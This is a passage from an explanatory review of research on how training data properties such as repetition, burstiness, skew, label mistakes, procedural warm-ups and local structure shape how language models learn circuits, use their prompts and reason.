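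The researchers trained one network on all of these inputs and another on a random sample of 2^14, or 16,384. Each update used the whole dataset. The network with the sample learned the task in 1,500 updates, and the one with every possible input needed more than 2,000. Because the cost of an update grows with the dataset, the difference in computation was far larger:

- Sample: 1,500 × 16,384 ≈ 25 million example evaluations
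- All inputs: more than 2,000 × 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1 billion

Liu and colleagues estimated the saving at about a hundredfold. The network with the sample had seen each example fewer times when it finished, so the number of repeats cannot explain why it was faster.

Their explanation is that a small sample makes the layers grow at better relative rates. The first layer has to find the relevant parts of the input, and the output layer weights what it finds. Updates to the first layer are proportional to the output weights, which start out small, so the first layer learns slowly until those weights grow. Across all the inputs, the updates to an output weight almost cancel out. In a random sample they cancel less completely, and because the sample stays the same, the remainder keeps moving the weight in much the same direction.

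The researchers proved this for a simpler task, in which the answer is the product of two values out of d. The initial push on an output weight is about 1/d when training uses all the inputs and about 1/√N when it uses a sample of N. For d = 100 and N = 400, the push from the sample is about five times as strong. The proof does not fully match the experiments, because the predicted advantage grows with network width, while the measured advantage was largest in narrow networks.

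If a small sample helps only by making the output weights grow, its labels should not matter. Liu and colleagues tested this by training networks first on a small sample with random labels and then on the large dataset with correct labels. This sped up learning about as much as starting on a small sample with correct labels did. The same method also helped transformers learn modular addition faster.

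Changing the layers directly also reduced the advantage of small datasets. In the parity task, the researchers made the first layer's starting weights smaller and the other layers' starting weights larger. With the best settings, networks trained on all the inputs did as well as those trained on the sample. Giving each layer its own learning rate also narrowed the gap considerably. Small datasets still had a practical advantage because they worked with a wider range of settings.

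Liu and colleagues also ruled out a simpler explanation, that repeating a small sample speeds up learning because the sample may contain slightly more +1s than −1s in some positions. Such imbalances helped the models that So, Lee and No trained on DNA alignment. In the parity task, however, removing the imbalances from the sample did not slow learning, and adding imbalances of the same size to a constant supply of new examples helped only a little.

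The two theories may partly describe the same thing in transformers. The settings that narrowed the gap there controlled the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes. With new data, the best starting scale for these weights was eight times the default, which makes attention much less uniform at the start. With 100 passes over a small dataset, it was only twice the default. The sparse-attention theory predicts this if uniform attention causes the delay. But under that theory the model learns part of the right answer first, so the theory does not explain why random labels help. It is also unclear how either theory would explain why Charton and Kempe's models failed when repeated and new examples came in separate batches.

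### When repetition teaches a circuit and when it only stores answers

Repetition speeds up learning when one circuit would solve every example and the model is slow to form it. Parity, modular multiplication and looking up a key all have this property. Ordinary text mostly lacks it, because it contains many separate patterns and facts, and a model learns more of them from new text than from repeated text. Liu and colleagues do not expect the same speed-up on many real text datasets, which are less structured and already contain many near-duplicates.

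A model can memorise repeated examples and still learn the circuit. Whether it does seems to depend on how much capacity the memorising takes and what else the model sees. A 35-million-parameter model could store the 50,000 repeated divisor problems using little of its capacity, and a general method still helped it solve the stream of new problems. The models that saw only a million problems, over and over, could lower their training loss by storing answers, and they stopped improving. Hernandez and colleagues also found little damage when the repeated subset was tiny, and the most when storing it probably took up much of the model's capacity.

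The effect of repetition also depends on which part of an example repeats. Copies of a whole document weakened induction heads, probably because a model that has seen a document a hundred times can store its continuation and has less need to copy from the prompt. Repeated keys in the look-up task helped models form induction heads. The values of these keys differed between prompts, so the model could not store the answer and had to find it in the prompt. Repetition within a prompt also affects whether a model uses the prompt at all. Varied restatements of a fact give the model the benefit of extra exposure without repeating the same wording.

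When a model needs both a circuit and broad knowledge, a developer can repeat a small dataset first and expand it later. On the parity task, transformers learned fastest when the dataset grew in six stages, and a similar schedule worked for biographies. Nobody has yet shown that this helps when pretraining a large model.

Neither theory clearly applies to the results on reasoning traces, because pretrained models already have working attention circuits. Repetition may have mainly taught these models to finish long solutions. Training every model to finish its answers before comparing them would show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

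## Which data teach a model to learn from its prompt?

If a prompt explains that a "plimb" is a kind of boat hook, a language model can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. Developers did not at first intend to teach this kind of in-context learning, which appeared in models they had trained only to predict the next token. Experiments since 2022 have traced it to a few properties of the training data, including burstiness, skew and, more surprisingly, occasional mistakes.

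### Learning new characters from eight examples

Text about a rare subject tends to be bursty. A model gains little from storing facts it will rarely need again, but it can use the first mentions in a document to predict the later ones. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether data like this produce in-context learning. They used images instead of text, with 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets.

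Each training sequence contained eight images of characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query. A 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters had to predict the query's label. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could either recall the label or copy it from a matching example. Another character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the model usually had to recall the label.

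Separate tests measured in-context and in-weights learning. The in-context test showed the model four drawings of each of two characters that were absent from the training data. One character was randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, so a model that guessed between them would be right half the time. The in-weights test used characters from the training data with their usual labels, but left the query's character out of the eight examples. The chance of guessing correctly was usually 1 in 1,600.

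A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With the share fixed at 90%, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. This was only partly because each character appeared less often, since the model with 1,600 characters learned their labels more slowly even after seeing each one the same number of times. The researchers then rotated and flipped the images to make 12,800 characters, and in-context learning improved again. However, some characters look the same when flipped, so the same image could now have more than one label.

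Giving each character several labels also improved in-context learning. The label could change from one sequence to the next but stayed the same within a sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning throughout a document, so the model had to use the prompt to tell which label was right. More varied images of each character also tended to improve in-context learning. This surprised the researchers, because variation makes it harder to match the query to an example in the prompt, but it apparently made recalling labels from training even harder.

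Unlike large language models, none of these models was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues therefore gave the 12,800 characters Zipfian frequencies, which become more skewed as the exponent s increases. With s = 0 the model learned only from the prompt, and with steep skew it mostly relied on recall. With s = 1 it did well on the in-context test and also recalled the labels of the ten most common characters. Those ten make up 29% of all occurrences at s = 1, which leaves plenty of rare characters for which the prompt is the best guide. At s = 2 the top ten make up 94%.

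The balance at s = 1 was only partial, because recall of all the other characters stayed at chance whatever the exponent. The in-context test also measured only which of the labels 0 and 1 the model rated as more likely. When the researchers counted every possible label, the model often chose ones that were not in the prompt, so it scored lower, though still above chance.

Bursty sequences did not teach every kind of network to learn from its prompt. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary, on the same data. None of the 60 runs, which used different learning rates, scored above chance on the in-context test. The recurrent networks were also no better than transformers at recalling labels, so specialising in recall does not explain their failure.

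### The circuit that copies from the prompt

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current item, can explain both these results and those of the Markov-chain models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Those with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short period early on, just as they became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

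*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the effects of burstiness, number of classes, variation and skew in a much smaller network. It had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier, and it was trained on random vectors instead of images. The first layer copied each item's content into a spare part of the following label's vector, which let the second layer find the label whose item matched the query and pass that label to the classifier.

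These steps are useless separately, which explains why the ability appears suddenly. In Reddy's simplified model, let a measure how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding item, b how strongly the second layer matches content, and c how strongly the classifier uses what it receives. With N examples in the prompt, the right label's advantage over the other labels there is

z = c × (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N), where y = b × e^a / (e^a + N).

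The quantities a, b and c all start at zero, and raising only one of them leaves z at zero. Training gets past this point because the classifier can first learn to choose any label from the prompt, which increases c. With 32 possible labels and eight in the prompt, this raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. After c increases, b and then a begin to reduce the error. When Reddy put every possible label in the prompt exactly once, choosing any label from the prompt no longer improved accuracy, and only two of six runs learned to copy the right label.

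The two kinds of learning trade off because either one can remove the errors that would have trained the other. More characters and more variation slow down learning to recall labels, while burstiness speeds up learning to copy them. When s = 1, the network stores the labels of the common characters before the induction head forms, but the many rare characters still cause enough errors to train the head. Once the head works, hardly any errors remain, so the network stops storing labels. This would explain why Chan and colleagues' models never memorised the rare characters.

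Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived the size of this effect for simplified two-layer transformers. Suppose the model has already stored what usually follows each common token. Let r be the share of predictions that follow a rare token, and v the share of the remaining cases in which a common token has an unusual continuation. The training signal for the induction head is then about

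r + (1 − r)v

times what it would be if the model had stored nothing. If r is 10% and v is 5%, the signal falls to 14.5% of its full strength. Burstiness works in the other direction. In a long prompt, the signal is proportional to the number of times the relevant pair appears, much as repeating the relevant token shortened the plateau in the sparse-attention experiments. Burstiness may also help by bringing related items closer together, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests after finding that induction heads form more slowly in longer contexts.

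### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar models for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Every sequence was bursty, so copying from the prompt would always have given the right answer, yet in-context learning rose to a peak and then slowly disappeared. The training loss was still falling as this happened, so a developer could not have detected the decline from the loss.

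Extra layers did not keep in-context learning from declining. More characters or a Zipfian distribution with s = 1 slowed the decline, but with s = 2 the model never learned from the prompt. A moderate penalty on large parameters stopped the decline for as long as training ran, but it also eliminated almost all in-weights learning. More drawings per character raised the peak but made the decline steeper, so the variation that encourages in-context learning early on may also make it fade sooner.

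Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a likely reason for the decline of in-context learning in two-layer transformers. After the decline, the models still used the prompt, but only as a list of candidate answers. Suppose the training data pair character X with label 24 and Y with label 25, but a prompt swaps the labels. Early in training, the model would follow the prompt and answer 25 for X. Later, it would pick 24 from the labels in the prompt, even though the prompt pairs 24 with Y. The later model did worse when the label from training was missing from the prompt, so it was not relying purely on recall.

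The two strategies shared the second layer, which copies a label from the prompt, and differed only in the first. In that layer, each label at first attended to the preceding item, as in an induction head, and later to itself. In-context learning persisted when the query was identical to an image in the prompt, rather than another drawing of the same character. With different drawings, it is probably replaced in the long run because matching them is less reliable than recalling a label that never changes.

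Reddy's networks did not lose the ability. They were smaller than the 2023 models and trained on freshly generated items, whereas the 2023 models saw the same images repeatedly. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise such data. Some of the Markov-chain models lost their ability to generalise in a similar way.

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied these questions in text rather than images. They trained an eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters excluding word embeddings, on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They tested whether it could recall a person's birthplace, university and other details, and whether it could find the same kinds of details about new people from a biography in the prompt. In a third test, the prompt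 contradicted what the model had learned in training.

When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall details from training but not to use details in its prompt. The next documents each contained six shuffled paragraphs, two differently worded ones for each of three people. The first paragraph about a person gave the model practice in recall, and the second let it copy from the first. The model learned both skills, copying first. But when the prompt conflicted with what it had learned in training, it now almost always followed the prompt, even for people whose details it could recall with near certainty.

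A few mistakes in the training data changed this. The researchers replaced 1% of the details in the earlier paragraphs with random ones and left the later paragraphs correct, so copying could be right at most 99% of the time. When answering from memory, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 99.7%. Memory was now slightly more reliable than copying, and the model came to rely on it during training.

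Unfortunately, the model also became much worse at using the prompt for people it had never seen, about whom it had nothing to recall. Its attention moved from the details in the prompt to the name in the question. Zipfian frequencies prevented most of this damage, probably because the model still needed the prompt for rare people:

| Details altered in earlier paragraphs | Accuracy on new people, equal frequencies | Accuracy on new people, Zipfian (s = 1) |
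|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

With 1% mistakes and s = 1, how the model handled conflicts between the prompt and its memory depended on how often the person appeared in the training data. It came to follow its memory for the most common 5% of people and continued to follow the prompt for the rarest 5%. This required both skew and mistakes in the data. For people who appeared often, the model trained on skewed data with mistakes followed its memory in 97% of conflicts, compared with 19.5% for the model trained on skewed data without mistakes. With s = 0.5, the ability to use the prompt faded, and with s = 2, most people appeared too rarely for the model to learn to recall them.

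Kim and colleagues found a similar course of learning in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and in OLMo-7B, using prompts that gave false capitals for real countries. The models learned to use the prompt before they could recall the capitals, and at first they answered with the false ones. By the end of pretraining, the largest Pythia model gave the true capital 87% of the time and the false one 5% of the time. Fine-tuning on instructions, a comparatively short stage, reversed this pattern, and the model then gave the true capital 18% of the time and the false one 78%.

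Changing only the share of mistakes in the small model's fine-tuning data also changed how much the model relied on its prompt. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could add mistakes to the data when a model will use unreliable web pages, and remove them when it will use a curated legal or medical database.

### Preparing for unusual tasks

Copying a label or a birthplace is a simple use of the prompt, but a model may also have to work out which task its examples come from. This was the case in the regression experiments, where the model needed to see enough different tasks before it could solve new ones. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study how the spread of those tasks affects performance. They describe each task by a list of numbers θ, drawn from a distribution π during training.

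One of their theorems covers an ideal learner that knows π. After T examples from a task θ*, its error in identifying the task is at most about

C × log(1/π(θ*)) / T,

where C does not depend on π. The less probable the task was in training, the more examples the learner needs to be convinced of it. If θ is a single number with a normal distribution, log(1/π) is 2.9 for a task two standard deviations from the centre and 51 for a task ten away. For a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the values are 3.7 and 9.7. Heavy tails therefore cost a little on fairly ordinary tasks and save a great deal on extreme ones.

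The other theorem describes a drawback of heavy tails when training includes only N tasks. A few extreme tasks then have a large influence on the average error, and a small sample may contain too many of them or none. The bound on the gap between training error and error on new tasks shrinks as 1/√N and contains the factor δ^(−1/q), where δ is the small probability that the bound may fail and q is the highest whole power of θ with a finite average. Heavier tails mean a smaller q. For δ = 1%, the factor is 10 with q = 2 and 1.7 with q = 9. Considering this factor alone, a distribution with q = 2 would need about 36 times as many tasks as one with q = 9 for the same guarantee.

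The researchers tested these predictions by training transformers on linear regression with 64 examples per prompt. With unlimited training tasks, models trained on a normal distribution did best on tasks near the centre, while those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage. The theory also predicts that more training tasks are needed when earlier values in a sequence strongly influence later ones. In an experiment on sequences, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when this influence was strong but barely changed the error when the influence was weak.

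Azizian and Hasan see the same trade-off in the character experiments, where moderate skew worked and extreme skew did not. The comparison is loose because a higher Zipf exponent makes rare characters rarer, while a heavier tail makes unusual tasks more common. Reddy's explanation, that the tail must cause enough errors to train the induction head, fits the character results more directly.

### Do the same data properties matter in large language models?

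The character experiments show that ordinary training can produce in-context learning without deliberately teaching it, provided the data are bursty and contain many rare items. They are weaker evidence about how large models use a prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed attention heads from 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, then gave them ten worked examples of natural-language tasks. *Function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, mattered most. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance hardly more than removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place.

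Models of this size still rely on induction heads to predict artificial token sequences. When *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed these heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, their predictions fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters became much worse at the task. Many function-vector heads also begin as induction heads during training, and Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads. If so, bursty data could still help large models learn from worked examples, but only indirectly.

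The fading of in-context learning may matter less for large models. Text has far more rare items than any of the character datasets, developers commonly use weight decay, and the Pythia models remained good at using invented capitals throughout pretraining. The biography experiments are closer to real training because they use next-token prediction, and their main sequence of events matches the Pythia and OLMo results. But nobody changed the training data of those larger models, so the match does not prove that repetition, mistakes and skew caused the sequence in them.

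Kim and colleagues warn that aggressive deduplication and balancing could leave models worse at combining the prompt with stored knowledge. Their results support the warning about balancing more than the one about deduplication, because they varied repetition within documents, which removing duplicate pages does not change. Hernandez and colleagues also found that many copies of whole documents weaken induction heads. A more direct test of burstiness would move sentences between documents, which keeps the frequency of every word but breaks up the clusters. It would also destroy the argument or story that connects the sentences, so it could not fully isolate burstiness.

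## What does a model draw on when it reasons?

A correct answer to (7 − 4) × 7 does not show whether a model recalled memorised arithmetic or followed a procedure, so researchers have studied the training data to tell which. Some trace answers back to phrases and documents in the corpus. Others train small models on simple procedures first and check whether this improves the models' reasoning.

### Counting phrases and passages

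To measure distributional memorisation, Wang and colleagues built a table of phrase pairs for each task. Each pair had one phrase from a question and one from its correct answer, and a separate model had to rate the two as close in meaning. Counts from the corpus then turned the table into a simple language model:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase.

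If "tallest mountain" occurred 10,000 times and 3,000 documents contained both it and "Mount Everest", the probability would be 0.3. The score is the rank correlation between these probabilities and those the real model assigns to the same answer phrases.

The researchers calculated this correlation for Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. On trivia questions, it was above 0.35 for three-word phrases, and larger models relied more on what was common in the corpus. On translation, no correlation was statistically significant, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the corpus. On a broad exam benchmark, the correlation for three-word phrases was higher for knowledge questions than for questions that needed calculation or logic. School mathematics problems also showed no significant correlation.

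The mathematics result is weak evidence about reasoning, because these models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and poor predictions also give a low correlation. The translation result is more convincing, since the larger models could translate to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for two tasks, using phrases that were either common or rare in the corpus. Common phrasing raised accuracy on trivia by 0.3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Rare phrasing raised accuracy on the mathematics problems, but by 1.6 points at most.

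Phrase counts miss paraphrases. A document that calls Everest "the highest peak on Earth" adds nothing to the count for "tallest mountain", although it states the same fact. The problem is worse for procedures, because two documents can show the same calculation without sharing a phrase.

Izzo counted whole passages instead. A passage's *empirical next-token distribution* records how often each token comes next in the corpus, as a share of the passage's occurrences. Izzo compared this distribution with a model's predictions by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Many of the closest matches were templates and standard pieces of code that occur very often and nearly always continue the same way.

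More surprisingly, the models did badly on some very common passages. Among passages that occurred at least 10,000 times, the distance for the 12-billion-parameter model tended to be larger when the continuations in the corpus were more varied (correlation 0.81). The distance was still 0.79 for the opening of a line of Java code that occurred 14,151 times. Random variation between training runs does not fully explain such mismatches, because repeated runs of the larger models agreed with each other better than with the counts.

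A language model is not a lookup table, even for text it trained on. But counting matches in the corpus works only for passages that occur there, and only for one token at a time. A half-finished solution to a new problem usually has no match, so the counts cannot show where the next step came from.

### Tracing worked answers to documents

Influence functions can estimate how a training document affects an answer even when the two share no wording. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied them to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic and found the slope of a line between two points. The larger model received the same slope questions and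 also solved linear equations. The researchers chose problem types that each model solved at least 80% of the time when it wrote out its steps.

They then scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens. A document's score estimates how much it raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer, including the steps. Some answers contain more information than others, so the researchers divided each score by the answer's −log probability.

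The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even when the researchers counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents. Yet the sample did contain the results of some steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that gave the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but ranked outside the top 500.

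Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked high instead. One was a JavaScript function that computed (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and another was an exam question about the same formula. Documents like these were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The same documents tended to matter across slope questions, whereas factual questions mostly depended on different ones. To check whether similar wording explained this overlap, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning. Most showed no such overlap.

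One likely reason for the contrast is that a document about any slope trains the model to subtract and divide in the right order, which helps it calculate every other slope, whereas only a document about Everest helps it much in recalling Everest's height.

A typical document had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in them, and the amount varied less between reasoning questions. This does not show that influence on reasoning was spread over more documents. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total positive influence on reasoning than on facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also warn that the difference in concentration may be noise, because the top document for the most extreme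 reasoning question was unrelated to that question.

Code and technical discussion seemed to matter for reasoning. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the ranking about ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code about twice as often. Both were also unusually common among the documents that made the answers less likely, so the ranking does not show that code helped overall.

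### How reliable are the scores?

Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the corpus, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the exact answers. The researchers think this unlikely, because the sample contained steps of many answers and these had little influence. Their calculation of influence covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treated attention as fixed. It also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers.

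As a check, they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random documents. Nobody has done this for the pretraining data of the Command R models, and it would take an enormous amount of computing. Retraining small models to check influence scores took Dai and colleagues about 5,700 GPU hours.

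Other tests give reasons to doubt influence functions. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor results on several tasks and attributes them to approximation errors, models that had not fully converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact in a model trained on Wikipedia. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. For sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", an ordinary keyword search found the right ones every time, while influence functions reached at most 30% in the largest model.

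If influence scores often miss sentences that state a fact, they could also miss documents that state the answer to a sum. The lack of answers in the top 500 documents is therefore fairly weak evidence that the Command R models did not use them. The slope formulas are better evidence that the models used procedures, because a faulty method would be unlikely to pick those formulas out of 5 million documents for nearly every slope question. A model may also use both answers and procedures, as suggested by the fact that models do better at arithmetic with common numbers.

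### Practising procedures before language

Researchers can test whether procedures cause the benefit by training a model on *procedural data* alone before training it on any language. This data is the output of a simple program, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists or copied sequences, and it contains no facts about the world.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, briefly trained two-layer transformers on one kind of procedural data before training them on another task. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98% on a task that required finding one of 30 values in a prompt. The brackets may have helped because matching them requires the model to look back for the right opening bracket.

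The table gives results for two other warm-ups, removing duplicates from a list and predicting the next state of a cellular automaton, which is a row of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. Reversed addition puts the last digits first, so the model can carry as it writes.

| Warm-up | Finding a value | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
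| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Removing duplicates, all layers kept | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Removing duplicates, only attention layers kept | 89% | 81% | 54% | 98% |
| Cellular automaton, all layers kept | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Attention layers from removing duplicates, feed-forward layers from the automaton | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% |

A warm-up can also do harm. After a warm-up on removing duplicates, the model was worse at reversed addition whichever layers it kept. The useful part of what models learned from warm-ups was mostly in their attention layers, and resetting the feed-forward layers to random values often helped. In the 2025 study of the same small models, Shinnick and colleagues found a larger effect after a warm-up on copying sequences. Accuracy at finding a value was 18.8% when the model kept all its layers and 99.0% when it kept only the attention layers. Some of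 these figures are averages of runs that differed widely. The 89% in the table, for example, has a spread of 27 points.

Jiang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the warm-up's benefit. Shuffling the tokens within each procedural sequence removed the benefit, so token frequencies alone could not explain it. Most of the benefit also disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, so the warm-up had done more than give the weights a better overall scale.

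### Does the benefit survive ordinary pretraining?

After the warm-up, the same researchers trained models with about 124 million parameters on ordinary data. With 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed 55% of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss, so each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of web text. Models needed 67% of the usual data for code and 86% for mathematics, though the mathematics run used 10.4 million procedural tokens. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters also improved.

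Some of the gain carried over to new tasks. After ordinary training on code, a 124-million-parameter model that had received the warm-up solved some programming problems, while the model without it solved none in 80 attempts. For natural language, most of the benefit came from the feed-forward layers. This is odd because researchers usually associate these layers with stored facts, and procedural data contains no facts.

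Other kinds of artificial data have similar effects. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated data with automata whose update rules are small neural networks. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, and worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models given a warm-up on formal logical derivations reached 80% accuracy on linguistic tests with 36 billion fewer tokens than models without it.

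Lower loss and better grammar do not necessarily mean better reasoning. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning more directly, using models with 135 and 360 million parameters. Before language training, the models had a warm-up task based on a stack, a kind of memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Given the instructions "add A, add B, remove one, add C", the model had to work out that A and C were left. The warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the language training.

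The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions that required several facts from accompanying paragraphs. On the hardest set, MuSiQue, the warm-up raised the smaller model's score for word overlap with the correct answer by 3.9 points out of 100. The gains were on questions where each step depends on the one before, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. There was no consistent gain on questions that compared two separate facts. The benefit was not visible in the models' loss on ordinary text, which was no better than without the warm-up and slightly worse for the larger model.

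The gain lasted through all 2.7 billion tokens of the smaller model's language training. But the same stack exercises helped less when they came partway through language training, and not at all when they came after it. This fits the idea that early training determines which circuits a model builds on later, but the study did not examine the circuits.

It is also unclear why the stack worked. Models warmed up on a version where the first item added was the first removed did worse on the questions than models with no warm-up, even though that version also requires keeping track of a changing list. So practice at remembering a sequence does not explain the benefit by itself.

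Together, these experiments show that practice on procedures can cause later improvements in small models, but not that slope formulas taught Command R to calculate slopes. Testing that would require removing documents containing those formulas from a realistic corpus and retraining.

Code is harder to test than brackets because real code also contains comments, facts and explanations in English. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes one way to separate these, using matching instructions and answers in English and ten programming languages. The study altered the code by removing spaces, shuffling comments or turning it into pseudocode, then fine-tuned models from five families on the different versions. Comparing these models can show which features of code matter in fine-tuning, but not what code contributes during pretraining.

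### Why writing out steps helps

Writing out intermediate steps often improves a model's answer, even though it gives the model no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute this to the *local structure* of training data, meaning that closely related things tend to occur in the same documents. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but may not describe the city's climate, which is covered on the page about Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can connect the two pages by first writing "Paris".

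A chain of three variables shows how this works. Suppose that rain (A) affects traffic (B), and traffic affects whether buses are late (C), but rain delays buses only through traffic. Some documents mention rain and traffic, others mention traffic and buses, and none mention rain and buses. Traffic is heavy on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Buses are late 80% of the time in heavy traffic and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance of a late bus on a rainy day is then

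P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73,

where the sum covers heavy and light traffic. If half of all days are rainy, buses are late 48.5% of the time overall. A model that has never seen rain and late buses together tends to answer with something close to this overall figure. If it first generates the state of the traffic and then predicts the delay, its answers over many attempts average 73%. A single attempt gives either 80% or 10%, so it helps to repeat the process and average the results.

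Prystawski and colleagues proved that when variables form a chain and training includes only neighbouring pairs, an idealised learner gives a less biased answer by going through the intermediate variables than by predicting directly. They then trained ten-layer transformers, each on about 922 million tokens from one of ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. A typical training example gave the values of a few connected variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models were then tested on predicting one member of such a pair from the other.

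Generating intermediate variables first made these predictions much more accurate. The models did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate variables also made little difference when each training example included nearly all the variables. When the examples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models did not reliably learn the relationships they needed to connect. Direct prediction was already almost perfect for related variables that had often appeared together in training.

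Local data also made learning faster. With intermediate steps, a model trained on small groups of variables gave accurate answers after about 120 million tokens. Without steps, a model trained on complete examples, including the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well.

This theory explains how steps can connect relationships a model has already stored, but not how a model learns a general rule, such as the slope formula, and applies it to numbers it has never seen. Current models also train on worked solutions, so they do not have to discover useful steps from the structure of documents alone.

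Prystawski and colleagues suggest that developers build datasets from small groups of strongly related facts that together cover a subject. The groups would have to overlap. If no document linked rain to traffic, or none linked traffic to buses, writing about traffic would not help a model connect rain and late buses.

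## When can a model combine facts learned separately?

A model might learn from separate documents that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call "When was Barack's wife born?" a *two-hop* question because answering it requires both facts, and they call Michelle, who links them, the *bridge entity*. The model can connect the facts by writing "Barack's wife is Michelle" and then recalling Michelle's birth year. It can also answer "1964" directly, but then it has to identify Michelle internally. Whether a model learns to answer two-hop questions without writing the intermediate step depends heavily on which facts its training data combine.

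Models can struggle to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, even when the prompt supplies the facts. A later part of the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began describes transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, such as 1987 for Ann, and then linked other people to them, for example by saying that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model had to give Bob's birth year immediately. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models had no post-training, and larger ones may well learn the skill.

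### Silent composition in an invented world

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied facts that a model has to recall from training. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and generated 20 random facts about each entity. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts separately, and on two-hop questions that used only 95% of them. The model had to give the final answer directly.

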